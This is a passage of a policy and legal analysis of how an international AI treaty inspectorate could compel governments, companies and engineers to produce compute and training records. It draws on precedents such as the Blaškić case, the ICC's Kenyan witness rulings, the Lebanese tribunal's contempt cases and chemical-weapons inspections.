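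Routine inspection is harder to fit into these rules. A prosecutor who wants documents already has an accused person and a list of charges, which help to decide what is relevant. Inspectors on a routine visit may have no suspicion yet, and they most need to find undisclosed training runs. Under the four conditions, an order for "all logs" would probably fail. A treaty could avoid this by listing the types of record that every large data centre must keep and hand over on request. Inspectors would then need specific orders only for material outside the list.

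States can still dispute a specific order. On 30 January 1998 the tribunal ordered Croatia to produce the documents, this time by binding order. At a hearing that April, Croatia's representatives said the request covered a wider area and a longer period than the charges against Blaškić, according to *Binding-Order Hearing* (1998) by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, a news organisation that followed the trials. They also dismissed binding orders as "merely cosmetically changed subpoenas". The prosecutor replied that the judges, not the Croatian government, should decide what was relevant.

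### Who judges a claim of secrecy

Croatia had also argued that only a state can determine what its national security requires. It relied on the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice only took note when Britain refused to produce naval documents. The ICTY judges answered that that court's rules only let it call on states for documents, while the tribunal's own statute required states to comply and made no exception for security. They also thought that such an exception would defeat the tribunal's purpose, because military papers are often the best evidence of who ordered a war crime. They criticised laws in Australia and New Zealand that let the government refuse a request on security grounds.

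But the judges offered states a way to protect real secrets. A single judge would read the documents in private, without the other side present or a transcript taken. The state would supply certified translations so that the tribunal's translators did not have to see the documents. The judge would return any document that was irrelevant or whose value to the trial did not justify the security risk. The state could black out passages in the remaining documents if a senior official explained why in a signed statement.

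A state acting in good faith could withhold one or two exceptionally sensitive documents of little relevance and send a minister's affidavit instead. The minister would have to confirm that he had personally examined each document, describe it, and explain why it mattered little to the case and why the state wanted to withhold it. If the affidavit failed to convince the judge, the tribunal could find that the state had breached its duty. According to Cogan, one of the five appeal judges, Adolphus Karibi-Whyte, objected to the rules on the single judge and the translations.

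An AI treaty could borrow the principle that a government must justify its secrecy to somebody outside the government, but it would need to adapt the procedure. A judge can read and understand a military order, but she can't tell from training code whether a run broke a limit. She would need engineers and computers, and each additional person could leak the secrets. The secure facility that Cankaya and colleagues propose for re-running samples of the work would suit AI evidence better than a judge reading alone. The Blaškić procedure also covers only state secrets, while a developer's main worry is that competitors will learn its methods.

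After the binding order, Croatia again raised national security objections to handing over the documents. In March 2000 the tribunal convicted Blaškić and sentenced him to 45 years in prison. Croatia then announced that it would release newly discovered documents that the government of its late president, Franjo Tuđman, had withheld, and officials said they would help Blaškić's appeal. Cogan mentions this only in passing, but it shows that a binding order cannot be relied on to work by itself. The tribunal had a legal right to the evidence, yet it reached its verdict before Croatia released papers that might have helped the accused.

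### What changes when the power comes from a treaty

The tribunal had an unusually strong legal basis, which an AI inspectorate would probably lack. The Security Council created it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to respond to threats to peace with measures that all UN members must carry out. Normally no one can give orders to states, and the ICTY judges described their own power to do so as "novel and indeed unique". A treaty binds a state outside it only if that state chooses to accept its duties in writing, as Switzerland in effect did in 1995 when it passed a law to cooperate with the tribunal before it was a UN member.

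Some parts of the ruling would still apply to a treaty body. The rule about officials comes from general international law, so an inspectorate would have to address its orders to governments rather than ministers unless its treaty provided otherwise. It also could not fine a state unless the treaty allowed fines. The ruling on secrecy is less likely to apply, because it rested on a Chapter VII statute that contained no exception for national security. States that negotiate an AI treaty will write the exceptions themselves, and the states with the most advanced AI have the most information to protect.

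Cogan thought the tribunal could have relied on a treaty in the Blaškić case as well. Croatia had signed the 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia, which obliged its parties to cooperate in the investigation of war crimes. He argued that if McDonald had based her subpoena on that agreement, the appeal judges would very likely have upheld it, and the tribunal would have avoided claiming a power over every state in the world. He worried about a clash with the United States, which was an essential supporter of the tribunal and had its own intelligence files.

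The peace agreement would have given the tribunal a narrower claim, against a state that had expressly promised to help, but it probably would not have saved the subpoena. The appeal judges objected to penalties against states in general, and a promise to cooperate does not create penalties. Cogan accepts that enforcement would still have depended on the Security Council. But his point about avoiding a needless fight with a powerful supporter also applies to AI, since the United States is home to several leading developers.

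### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a better model for an AI treaty body, because states created it by treaty, in Rome in 1998. An early draft would have let it issue subpoenas, but Chaumette notes that the final text left them out. Under article 93, the court sends requests to member states, which must comply. If a state objects that a request conflicts with a fundamental principle of its law, it consults with the court, and if they can't agree, the court must change the request. A state can also refuse to hand over evidence related to its national security. If the court finds that a refusal breaks the treaty, article 87(7) lets it refer the matter to the assembly of member states, or to the Security Council if the Council referred the case to the court.

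Cogan considers these rules too weak to guarantee a fair trial. He had praised the Blaškić appeal judges for working realistically with the powers they had, but the diplomats in Rome were free to create stronger ones. The drafters of any treaty have that freedom, but the governments negotiating it also hold the evidence. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same difficulty.

Article 72 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* sets out what happens when a state claims secrecy. The state and the court first look for a compromise, such as a narrower request, a summary, a private hearing or another source for the same facts. If that fails and the state still refuses, the judges can consult it again or refer it for breach of the treaty. They can't order the state to disclose the material, but they may infer from the material's absence whether a fact is true.

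Drawing conclusions from a state's refusal to hand over evidence is of limited use in a criminal trial, because the state is not the defendant. It would help inspectors more, because a government that refuses to release the logs of its own data centre is usually protecting itself or a company on its territory. An AI treaty could therefore let the inspectorate presume that a block of chips with no explained use was training a model until someone showed otherwise.

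The ICC statute also keeps the court from bypassing a state's security objections by going to individuals. If a person refuses to give evidence because it would harm national security, and the state confirms this, article 72 applies just as it does to the state's own papers. A state can also intervene if it learns that someone is about to disclose its secrets. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, an engineer who was ordered directly to hand over logs could refer the order to her government, and the inspectors would have to negotiate with the host state again.

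The court can act alone on a state's territory in a few cases. Article 57(3)(d) lets its judges authorise the prosecutor to take specific investigative steps without the state's cooperation, but only if the state is clearly unable to carry out a request because it has no functioning authority to do so. A capable government that refuses does not meet that test, and governments that host large data centres are usually capable. Article 99(4) lets the prosecutor carry out some measures that need no compulsion, such as examining a public place without altering it or interviewing a willing witness, without state officials present if necessary. AI inspectors could use a similar rule to interview a willing employee, but not to enter a private data centre.

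### The Kenyan witnesses

In 2013 the International Criminal Court had to decide whether it had any power to compel witnesses. It was trying William Ruto, Kenya's deputy president, and Joshua arap Sang, a former journalist, over the violence that followed the country's 2007 election. Eight prosecution witnesses had stopped cooperating or no longer wanted to testify. The prosecutor asked the judges to summon them and to have Kenya compel them to appear.

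Kenya's attorney general and the defence replied that the court could compel only witnesses who were already in The Hague, according to International Justice Monitor's *Judges Order Eight Witnesses in Ruto and Sang Trial to Appear*. Article 93 gave their argument some support. It obliges states to help with the "voluntary appearance" of witnesses, and a critic in the Nairobi Law Monthly wrote that lawyers had long read those words as barring both the court and states from compelling witnesses.

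In April 2014 the trial judges ruled two to one for the prosecutor. MacKenzie's (2014) *ICC Trial Chamber Summonses Witnesses and Requests Kenyan Cooperation* reports that the majority presumed the member states had meant to create a court with every power it needed. International Justice Monitor's *Judge Disagrees that Kenyan Government Can Compel Unwilling Witnesses to Appear* reports that the dissenting judge, Olga Herrera Carbuccia, agreed that the court could summon unwilling witnesses but disagreed that Kenya had to force them to come.

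The ICC's appeal judges unanimously upheld the decision in October 2014 (*Judgment on the appeals of William Samoei Ruto*). They found that article 64(6)(b), which lets trial judges require witnesses to attend, legally obliges the witnesses themselves. Under article 93(1)(b), on the taking of evidence, the court can also ask a member state to compel them to appear, either by video link or before judges sitting in that state. The witnesses did not have to travel to The Hague, so the term "voluntary appearance" still had some meaning.

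A treaty body can therefore have power over private people without a Security Council resolution. But compelling the eight witnesses took two separate duties, their own duty to testify and Kenya's duty to make them. The court itself had little to threaten them with. Its statute provides for up to five years in prison for offences such as giving false testimony or destroying evidence, but ignoring a summons isn't one of those offences. The fines for refusing to follow the court's directions apply only to people present before it.

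Getting records through a state can also be slow. IWPR's *ICC Summons Witnesses for Prosecution in Ruto Case* reports that in the separate case against Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, judges ordered the Kenyan authorities to provide evidence including his financial records, which prosecutors had requested two years earlier. Bank records may survive such a delay, but a data centre could overwrite its logs and replace many of its chips in that time. An AI treaty would need a duty to preserve records from the moment a request arrives, and preferably before.

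An inspectorate could not count on judges to fill gaps in its treaty as generously as they did for the ICC. The Blaškić judges preferred to use the word "inherent" only for powers tied to judicial functions, and an inspectorate holds no trials. It could argue instead that it has whatever powers are essential to its duties, as the International Court of Justice has accepted for the United Nations. But the Blaškić judges refused to infer a power to punish states from a statute that never mentioned one, and a company's lawyers could likewise argue that an AI treaty gives no power to issue orders to private people unless it says so. The negotiators would be wise to write the power to issue such orders into the treaty, together with the host state's duty to enforce them.

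## How the position changes when the target is a company

Companies hold most of what AI inspectors would need, but international courts have mostly dealt with states and individuals. Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over natural persons, not companies. France proposed at the 1998 conference that the court should try companies too, but the delegates could not agree, partly because many countries' own laws did not hold companies criminally liable.

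Treaties usually deal with companies through states. The 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials, for instance, requires each member to make companies liable under its own law. But international law does not stop states from creating a body with direct authority over companies, and one international tribunal has tried two companies.

### The Lebanese contempt cases

The UN Security Council set up the Special Tribunal for Lebanon in 2007 to try those responsible for killing Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister. In August 2012 a Lebanese station, Al Jadeed TV, broadcast five episodes about people it presented as the tribunal's confidential witnesses. In January 2013 the newspaper Al Akhbar published articles that claimed to identify 32 of them. In 2014 a judge charged the companies behind the two outlets, New TV and Akhbar Beirut, with contempt, along with a news manager at the station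 and the editor of the newspaper.

The tribunal's contempt rule applied to "any person who" knowingly and wilfully interfered with its work. In July 2014 the contempt judge, Nicola Lettieri, dismissed the charges against New TV because he thought "person" meant a human being. Appeal judges overruled him by two votes to one on 2 October. In November he still refused to try Akhbar Beirut, the company charged in the other contempt case, because he did not consider himself bound by the appeal decision.

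He gave his reasons in the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Decision on Motion Challenging Jurisdiction* (2014). Criminal law has to make clear in advance who can be punished and for what, and judges may not extend it by analogy. He wrote that a law against ill-treating animals could cover wild animals as well as domestic ones, but not robotic ones. He found no modern legal system in which "person" included companies unless another provision made that explicit. Countries that punish companies also have detailed rules on when an employee's crime counts as the company's, and the tribunal had none. No international criminal tribunal had indicted a company. When the Yugoslavia tribunal prosecuted the author Florence Hartmann over confidential information in a book, it did not charge her publisher.

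The appeal judges started from the tribunal's need to protect its own proceedings. They found that in a legal context the ordinary meaning of "person" can include legal entities, according to an extract from ASIL, the American Society of International Law. They reviewed the law of more than 40 countries and concluded that most hold companies accountable in some way, but accepted that international law did not oblige states to make companies criminally liable. Lebanese law already made companies criminally liable, so a Lebanese broadcaster could have foreseen the risk.

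In January 2015 a second appeal panel, which included two of the same judges, unanimously allowed the case against Akhbar Beirut to proceed. The panel thought it would be odd if a Lebanese company could be punished for interfering with a Lebanese court but not with an international tribunal guided by Lebanese law. This argument is better than the survey of other countries, but it helps only where local law already punishes companies. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the dispute by writing "natural or legal person".

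### Two verdicts and an unpaid fine

The New TV case is particularly relevant to inspectors because one of the charges concerned a judge's order. The order, dated 10 August 2012, required the removal of the episodes, but they stayed online. Judge Lettieri acquitted the company in 2015, and the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Public Redacted Version of Judgment on Appeal* (2016) upheld the acquittal.

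Both courts took their test from Lebanese law. The prosecutor had to identify a particular person who had committed the offence and show that this person was a director, manager or representative of the company, or an employee with explicit authority to act in its name. He also had to show that the person had acted on the company's behalf or with its means.

He proposed Karma Al Khayat and Mariam Al Bassam. Al Khayat was the station's deputy head of news. Lettieri convicted her and fined her €10,000, but found that she had no authority to act for the company. The appeal judges overturned her conviction because nobody had proved that she received the order, which a tribunal official had emailed to her and which might have gone to her junk folder. Al Bassam helped manage the news department, but Lettieri was not satisfied that she could take the episodes down.

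The prosecutor objected that this test would catch small firms and let large, complex ones escape. He wanted the judges to combine the acts and knowledge of several employees, and cited the Malabo Protocol, an African treaty that allows this for knowledge. The appeal judges did not decide whether that would be a better rule, because he had not explained which employees he meant or how they satisfied the rest of the test. But the problem he raised would be serious at an AI developer, where one engineer might start an undeclared training run, another might manage the logs, and a lawyer in a different country might receive the inspectors' order. It could be hard to find one person with both the knowledge and the authority that the Lebanese test requires.

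Lettieri convicted Akhbar Beirut in July 2016. Kopylova (2016) notes in *Akhbar Beirut S.A.L. Guilty of Contempt, STL Found* that this was the first time an international criminal tribunal had convicted a company of contempt. He fined the company €6,000 and its editor, Ibrahim Al Amin, €20,000, when the maximum fine was €100,000.

The tribunal then had to rely on Lebanon to deliver the sentence and collect the money. The editor and the company's representatives refused to accept the papers when officials telephoned. According to the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Order on Payment of Fine Pursuant to Rule 135* (2016), the Lebanese authorities eventually posted copies on a wall at the editor's last address and on the glass of the information desk in the company's building. The tribunal had received neither fine by the deadline of 30 September 2016.

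The tribunal received the editor's fine in August 2018. Two months later the company still had not paid, and the tribunal said that Lebanon remained obliged to enforce the sentence (the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Contempt case STL-14-06 against Mr Ibrahim Al Amin closed* (2018)). Naharnet's news report *STL* says the editor paid after "a number of measures to enforce the sentence" but does not list them. The tribunal's rules allowed a judge to convert an unpaid fine into up to 12 months in prison. This may be why the editor paid and the company did not, since a company cannot be imprisoned.

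### What inspectors could take from these cases

The rulings show that a company can be required to obey an international body, but they only protect a court's own trials. An AI treaty would still have to give inspectors the power to issue orders and set its own rule on when a company is at fault. Kopylova points out that the judges chose Lebanese law partly because the companies were registered and active in Lebanon, which leaves it unclear what law would apply to a company from elsewhere. A developer with its headquarters, chips and logs in three different states might face three different tests. She suggests looking instead to the international rules on when an organisation is responsible for a wrongful act, which do not require finding a guilty individual first. For inspections, a company could be in breach if its logs do not arrive by the deadline. The treaty could also require each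 company to name a representative with authority to receive orders and carry them out, which would avoid disputes over whether the company had received an order.

The ICC probably cannot try companies, even for offences such as destroying evidence, because article 25(1) of the Rome Statute limits the court to natural persons and makes no exception for such offences. Kopylova thinks the Statute might allow such trials.

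### Duties a company accepts by contract

A company can also accept duties to an international body by signing a contract with it, as deep-sea mining companies do. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mineral exploration and mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. To explore or mine there, a company needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a member state, normally the state of its nationality. If another member state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too, so a parent company cannot easily escape stricter oversight by using a subsidiary in a lenient country.

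The convention gives the Authority the right to inspect all installations used for mining activities in its area. The standard exploration contract requires the contractor to let inspectors board its vessels and examine logs, equipment, records and data. Its employees must help the inspectors and not obstruct them, and the contractor must provide food and accommodation where appropriate. The Authority has to give reasonable notice, with the inspectors' names and the expected length of the visit. A contract for data centres could copy most of this, but it would need an exception to the notice requirement, because an operator could edit its logs before the inspectors arrived.

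If a contractor commits serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, the Authority can suspend or end its rights. It can also impose financial penalties. Except in emergencies, the contractor must have a chance to challenge these decisions in court before they take effect. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of a tribunal in Hamburg, hears disputes between contractors and the Authority, and companies can appear before it in their own right. Its decisions are enforceable in every member state in the same way as those of that state's highest court. The Authority cannot seize assets itself, but it can seek enforcement in any member state where the company has assets, without having to argue the case again. National law still has to provide a procedure for this.

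The company's contract does not relieve the sponsoring state of its own duties. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, had sponsored a mining company and worried that it might owe more for damage than it could afford. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority asked the chamber for an advisory opinion, which the judges gave in 2011. They held that a sponsoring state has a duty of *due diligence*: it must do its best to make the company comply, but need not guarantee the result. The state needs laws and officials to enforce them, and a contract with the company is not enough. A state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for the company's violations. The judges applied the same general standard to rich and poor states, to discourage companies from seeking out sponsors with weak rules.

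An AI treaty could combine duties in the same way. The developer and the data centre's owner would each be bound by contract to give the inspectorate access, and the home state and the host state would have to supervise them. If a company refused access, the inspectorate could rely on the contract without first proving that a government had failed in its duty to supervise.

The difficulty is persuading companies to sign inspection contracts. Mining companies sign their contracts because the convention bars its members from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside the system. An AI developer needs nothing comparable from an international body. States would have to create the incentive, for example by allowing large sales of AI chips only to companies that had signed. The few states that control the supply of advanced chips could do this even for data centres abroad, much as the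 United States did in November 2026 when it began to require licences for renting out computing power.

Companies may also try to bypass the system. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining under a US law. Within days, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through a US subsidiary for American permits to mine in international waters, while other subsidiaries held contracts with the Authority. An AI developer could similarly sign through one subsidiary and train its models through another. An inspection contract would therefore need to cover the whole corporate group, and states would have to stop supplying chips to any part that stayed outside.

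### Prison, fines and licences

A court can imprison an uncooperative witness but not a company. Lettieri noted that the tribunal's rule allowed only prison or a fine, and that prison was "clearly not applicable to legal persons". Some national courts can imprison the people in charge instead. In England, a director can go to prison for a company's contempt. Sheikh Abdullatif, a director outside England, argued that this power did not extend beyond the country's borders. A judge ruled against him in 2013, according to *Darren Burrows*, a barrister's profile from One Essex Court. The Court of Appeal agreed with the judge in 2014, but the English authorities still could not arrest Abdullatif abroad.

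Fines are better suited to companies, provided the fines are large enough. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume, the 50,000 chips in the declared training run would cost $1.5 billion. The Lebanese tribunal's maximum fine of €100,000 is about the price of four chips. A developer might willingly pay that much every day if keeping inspectors out gained it a few weeks' lead.

A company also has property that it cannot easily move, such as a data centre with a 100 MW power connection, whereas an engineer can leave the country overnight. Courts can freeze the company's bank accounts, and governments can withdraw its operating licence or exclude it from public contracts. The most direct sanction would be to forbid the company to run any chips that inspectors are not allowed to see. This would cost it money every day and stop the suspected training run. It could also hurt innocent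 customers, such as a hospital renting machines in the same building, so the order should cover only the disputed block of chips where inspectors can separate it from the rest.

The advantage of targeting a company is that several states may be able to take such measures against it, while only the state an engineer is in can arrest her.

### Evidence that could incriminate

In the United States, a company has to hand over records even if they prove that it broke the law. The Supreme Court decided this in *Hale v. Henkel* in 1906. A grand jury investigating the tobacco trade had ordered Edwin Hale, an officer of MacAndrews & Forbes, to testify and to bring the company's papers. The Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the court refused to extend this protection to companies. It reasoned that the state creates companies and gives them privileges, so it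 must be able to check whether companies have abused those privileges.

The court held that companies, like people, are protected from unreasonable searches, and that the order to MacAndrews & Forbes had asked for far too much. Handing over so many papers could have brought the business to a stop. Inspectors who demanded every file on a developer's servers would invite the same objection.

In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), Randy Braswell, who ran two small companies, argued that producing their papers would incriminate him personally. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that he had to produce them because he held them for the companies, not for himself. Prosecutors could use the papers against him, but they could not tell a jury that he had handed them over. The court had already ruled in *Curcio v. United States* (1957) that a records keeper does not have to say where missing records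 are if the answer would incriminate him.

In the United States, an engineer could not withhold a company's scheduler logs just because they showed that she had started an undeclared run, but she could refuse to explain the run or say where she had put any missing logs. Encryption keys are a harder case because US courts disagree about whether a suspect must reveal a memorised password. If the keys are in a company's secure storage, an order to the company probably avoids this problem.

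Companies have somewhat more protection in the European Union. In 1989 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a demand for information that the European Commission had sent to Orkem, a French chemicals firm suspected of fixing prices. Orkem had to answer factual questions and supply documents, even damaging ones, but the Commission could not force it to give answers that amounted to admitting the offence, because proving the offence was the Commission's job. Under this rule, an inspector could make a company say which jobs ran on the second block of chips in a given week, but not whether it had broken the treaty.

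People in the EU have a broader right to silence than companies do. Italy's financial regulator fined a man, identified as DB, who had declined to answer its questions about insider dealing. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that authorities may not punish a person for refusing to give answers that could expose him to criminal charges or similar penalties. The court expressly distinguished its earlier decisions on companies. When a company and an employee can both supply a file, inspectors will therefore usually do better to request it from the company and question the employee only about matters the files don't cover.

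### Several countries, one corporate group

An international developer usually consists of many companies. The parent may own the models, while one subsidiary leases the data centre and another employs the engineers. Each is a separate legal person, so an order to one does not automatically bind the others.

US courts ask whether the company before them has "possession, custody, or control" of the requested documents. Some courts require a legal right to obtain them, while others accept the practical ability to do so. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares and appoints its directors will usually meet either test for the subsidiary's documents. Getting a parent's files through a subsidiary is harder. If a developer's only presence in a treaty state is a sales office, that office may never have had access to the checkpoints or training code and may have no way to get them.

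The case of Marc Rich, a Swiss commodity trading company, shows the reach and the limits of such orders. In 1982 a US grand jury demanded records that the company kept in Switzerland, as part of a tax investigation involving its American subsidiary. The company resisted, and a US court fined it $50,000 a day. It had business in the United States to protect, and it eventually paid more than $21 million. But in 1983 the Swiss authorities seized the records to stop them from leaving the country, and the court could not obtain them from the Swiss government.

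An AI treaty could have each developer list in advance its subsidiaries and the places where it keeps its records, and promise that every company in the group would produce records held by any of them. Member states would promise not to block the transfer of those records, but a state outside the treaty could still block it.

### Ordering an employee instead

If a company refuses to cooperate, an inspectorate with power over individuals could send its order to the engineer who keeps the logs. She may want to help, and if the host state is willing to arrest her, the threat of prison may put more pressure on her than a fine would put on her employer.

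An employee named in an order usually cannot do much without her employer's cooperation. The company can cancel her login within minutes, and a well-run developer may require two people to approve any large transfer of data. This problem partly decided the New TV case, because Judge Lettieri could not tell whether Mariam Al Bassam was able to carry out the order. Inspectors should find out who has access before they choose whom to name, and they could ask for an access list as part of a routine declaration.

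An engineer's employer may also tell her not to comply. Most AI engineers have signed confidentiality agreements, and the logs belong to the company, so an engineer who copies them for an inspector risks dismissal and a trade secrets lawsuit. US law protects someone who reports a suspected violation in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to suitable people inside the company. Neither law mentions international inspectors. The Blaškić judges thought a witness had to obey their tribunal whatever national law said, but their view would not reinstate an engineer dismissed for complying.

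Implementing legislation could remove much of this conflict. It could cancel any contract term or instruction that forbids an employee to comply, and bar the employer from dismissing or suing her for complying. It should also excuse her if she tried to comply and the company locked her out. Otherwise the inspectorate could punish a junior employee for the directors' decision.

When inspectors need records, it would usually be fairer to order the company and the responsible employee to produce them, with both orders issued at the same time. The company would then have to give her the access she needs, and no one could single her out for volunteering. For testimony, the inspectors would need to approach her alone, because a company lawyer in the room might keep her from speaking freely.

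### Laboratories under state direction

All of this assumes the company is private. The Blaškić rule bars international bodies from giving orders to state officials about their official work, so a government might try to protect a laboratory by claiming that its staff work for the state.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that advises the UN, set out international law's rules on when conduct counts as a state's. The conduct of a ministry, or of anyone else who is part of the government under national law, always counts. A company's conduct counts when it is using governmental powers that the law gives it, such as running a prison, or when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

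Government ownership alone does not meet any of these tests. The manager of a government-owned data centre is an official if a ministry runs the site directly. If the government only owns the shares of a company that sells computing power, the manager is normally an ordinary employee, and inspectors could send him an order. Regulation is not enough either. Anthropic's engineers did not become US officials by complying when the US government made the company suspend foreign users' access to two models in June 2026.

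The amount of government direction required is less clear. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and equipped. The court held that this support was not enough, and that responsibility would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a government could give a laboratory money, chips and security clearances without turning the laboratory's staff into state agents, unless it also directed the particular training run.

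The Yugoslavia tribunal used a looser test in 1999, in the Tadić case. A state needed only overall control of an organised armed group, including a part in planning the group's operations. The International Court of Justice rejected this as a general test of state responsibility in 2007. If judges still applied it to companies, a laboratory that followed a government's research programme might count as part of the state even though its managers chose each training run.

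The status of some laboratories would be disputed under any test. The US government owns Los Alamos, where scientists design nuclear weapons, but a private contractor, Triad National Security, runs it and employs the staff. The staff do their weapons work for the government under the energy department's direction, so a model they trained for that work would very probably count as the state's.

One company can also do both commercial and defence work. Suppose the developer in the earlier example uses its declared 50,000 chips for a commercial chatbot, and the second block for a model that the defence ministry has ordered and whose training the ministry directs. If the same engineer keeps the logs for both, the inspectorate could order her to hand over the chatbot entries but would have to ask the government for the rest. A company with one defence contract would therefore be tempted to describe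 any training run it didn't want inspected as defence work.

The engineer might not be protected even for the ministry's run. The Commission's rules cover when a state is responsible for an act, not who may receive an order. The Blaškić judges relied on the idea that an official's acts belong to the state, but they were discussing ministers and other officials, not contractors. A company's lawyers would argue that the same reasoning applies to the engineer, but no court has settled the point for AI developers.

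If a government claims a laboratory as its own and tells the company to turn inspectors away, the refusal becomes the state's act, and the state has broken the treaty. Negotiators could therefore have the treaty treat every laboratory as private unless its government had declared in writing, before any dispute, that it directs the work. A government that made this declaration would have to give the inspectorate the records itself, by the same deadline that would have applied to the company.

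## How chemical and nuclear inspectors enter private sites

International inspectors already enter many private factories. The OPCW (2025) reported 200 inspections of industrial sites in 2024. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence*). Each body's treaty obliges the state to admit inspectors, and the state in turn obliges the owners, because neither body has power over them.

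### A routine visit to a chemical plant

Suppose a British company makes 12 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists it in Schedule 2, which covers chemicals with limited commercial use that could serve as weapons or ingredients of weapons. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little use except as weapons, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in bulk. Britain must declare any site that makes more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year, and inspectors may visit any site that makes more than ten.

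The company reports its figures to the UK's national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. Article VII of the convention, as published by the OPCW, requires every member to have such an office and to pass the laws needed to carry out its duties. Under Article VI, the state makes the declaration and gives inspectors access. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the government compiles its declaration from information sent by companies, universities and public bodies, and submits it within 90 days of the end of the year.

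The OPCW then chooses which sites to visit. For Schedule 2 plants it considers the risk each site poses, and the convention's Verification Annex requires it to keep the timing unpredictable. No plant site gets more than two of these inspections a year, and British Schedule 2 sites have had only one every three or four years, according to the UK government's guide for site managers, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

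The OPCW notifies the government, not the company, before an inspection. It gives at least 24 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country for Schedule 1 sites, 48 hours before it reaches a Schedule 2 plant, and 120 hours before it reaches any of the remaining sites. The government has an hour to acknowledge the notice, and its officials phone the company at once. By then the government has already had a chance to vet the inspectors. Part II of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets a state reject any proposed inspector within 30 days without giving a reason. The state can also object later, but it can't remove anyone from a team once it has received notice of the inspection.

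Two to four inspectors usually come. At the airport they meet a British escort team, normally two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. The escorts check the inspectors' passports, written mandate and sealed equipment, and take them to the plant within 12 hours. For the rest of the visit, the escorts make sure that the inspectors get what the convention entitles them to, while protecting the company's secrets and keeping the inspectors within their mandate. In India the escorts are also the enforcement officers, according to the country's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, so the inspectors arrive with someone who has powers under national law.

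At the plant, company staff brief the inspectors on the site for up to three hours. The inspectors choose what to see, which may include control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and disused buildings. They can't operate any equipment, and they must ask staff or officials to take photographs. They may interview any employee, but only with a government representative present. If the representative considers a question irrelevant and the lead inspector insists on it, the government answers in writing.

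The inspectors then use the company's records to calculate a *mass balance*, which compares the amount of a chemical that came in or was made with the amount that left or remains. If the plant began the year with 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol, made 12 and ended with 3, its sales, consumption and waste should add up to 11 tonnes. The earlier comparison of declared chip-hours with the work a training run needed is similar but less exact, because the useful work in a chip-hour depends on the engineering.

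The inspectors occasionally want samples too. Site staff normally take them while the inspectors watch, and the state may keep a portion. The inspectors analyse the samples on site if possible, and otherwise at least two approved laboratories do so.

Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors give the escorts and the company their preliminary findings, and both can point out errors or sensitive details. Before the team leaves, British officials check that it has erased its computers' hard drives and is taking no documents without the plant's consent. If missing records or locked rooms prevented the inspectors from confirming the declaration, they record an "uncertainty". This is rare and reflects badly on the state, because every other member learns that the state couldn't show it was complying. The company can face prosecution under British law.

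Of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024, 11 were at Schedule 1 sites, 42 at Schedule 2 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. The other 137 were at plants that make none of the listed chemicals in declarable amounts but have equipment that could. A visit therefore doesn't imply wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to accept. An AI inspectorate could do the same by regularly visiting large data centres that report no training. It would need many staff, since the Schedule 2 inspections took an average of 18 inspector-days each.

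### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover declared sites. If one member suspects another of making weapons, it can request a *challenge inspection* of any place on the other's territory, declared or not. Under Article IX, the suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. It must decide within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority, and neither state can take part in the decision.

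Part X of the annex, also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the timetable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American companies, gives it hour by hour. The table shows the latest permitted times for an undeclared site when the two sides can't agree at the airport on its perimeter.

| Hours after the team lands | What has to happen |
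|---|---|
| −12 | The state learns which site the inspectors want |
| 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and take over the watch on the exits |
| 108 | The inspectors get inside |
| 192 | The inspection ends |

The owner could therefore have five days between the first notice to the government and an inspector entering the site. Much of that time is for negotiating the perimeter. If the two sides don't agree within 72 hours, the state's proposed perimeter becomes final, though it must enclose the whole area the inspectors asked for. Meanwhile, the inspectors can take air and soil samples outside the fence and examine departing vehicles, within limits, but they can't search people or private cars leaving the site.

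No state had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, even though some states suspected violations. Cuba, for instance, accused the United States of breaking the convention at its Guantánamo Bay base but never used the procedure to settle the matter.

This is partly because a government has to make the accusation. The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as its director-general reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). The accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the owner used the five days to clean up, the suspect can claim that the inspectors cleared it. The Executive Council also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and should pay some of the cost.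 Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states tend not to use such procedures against a violator backed by a great power.

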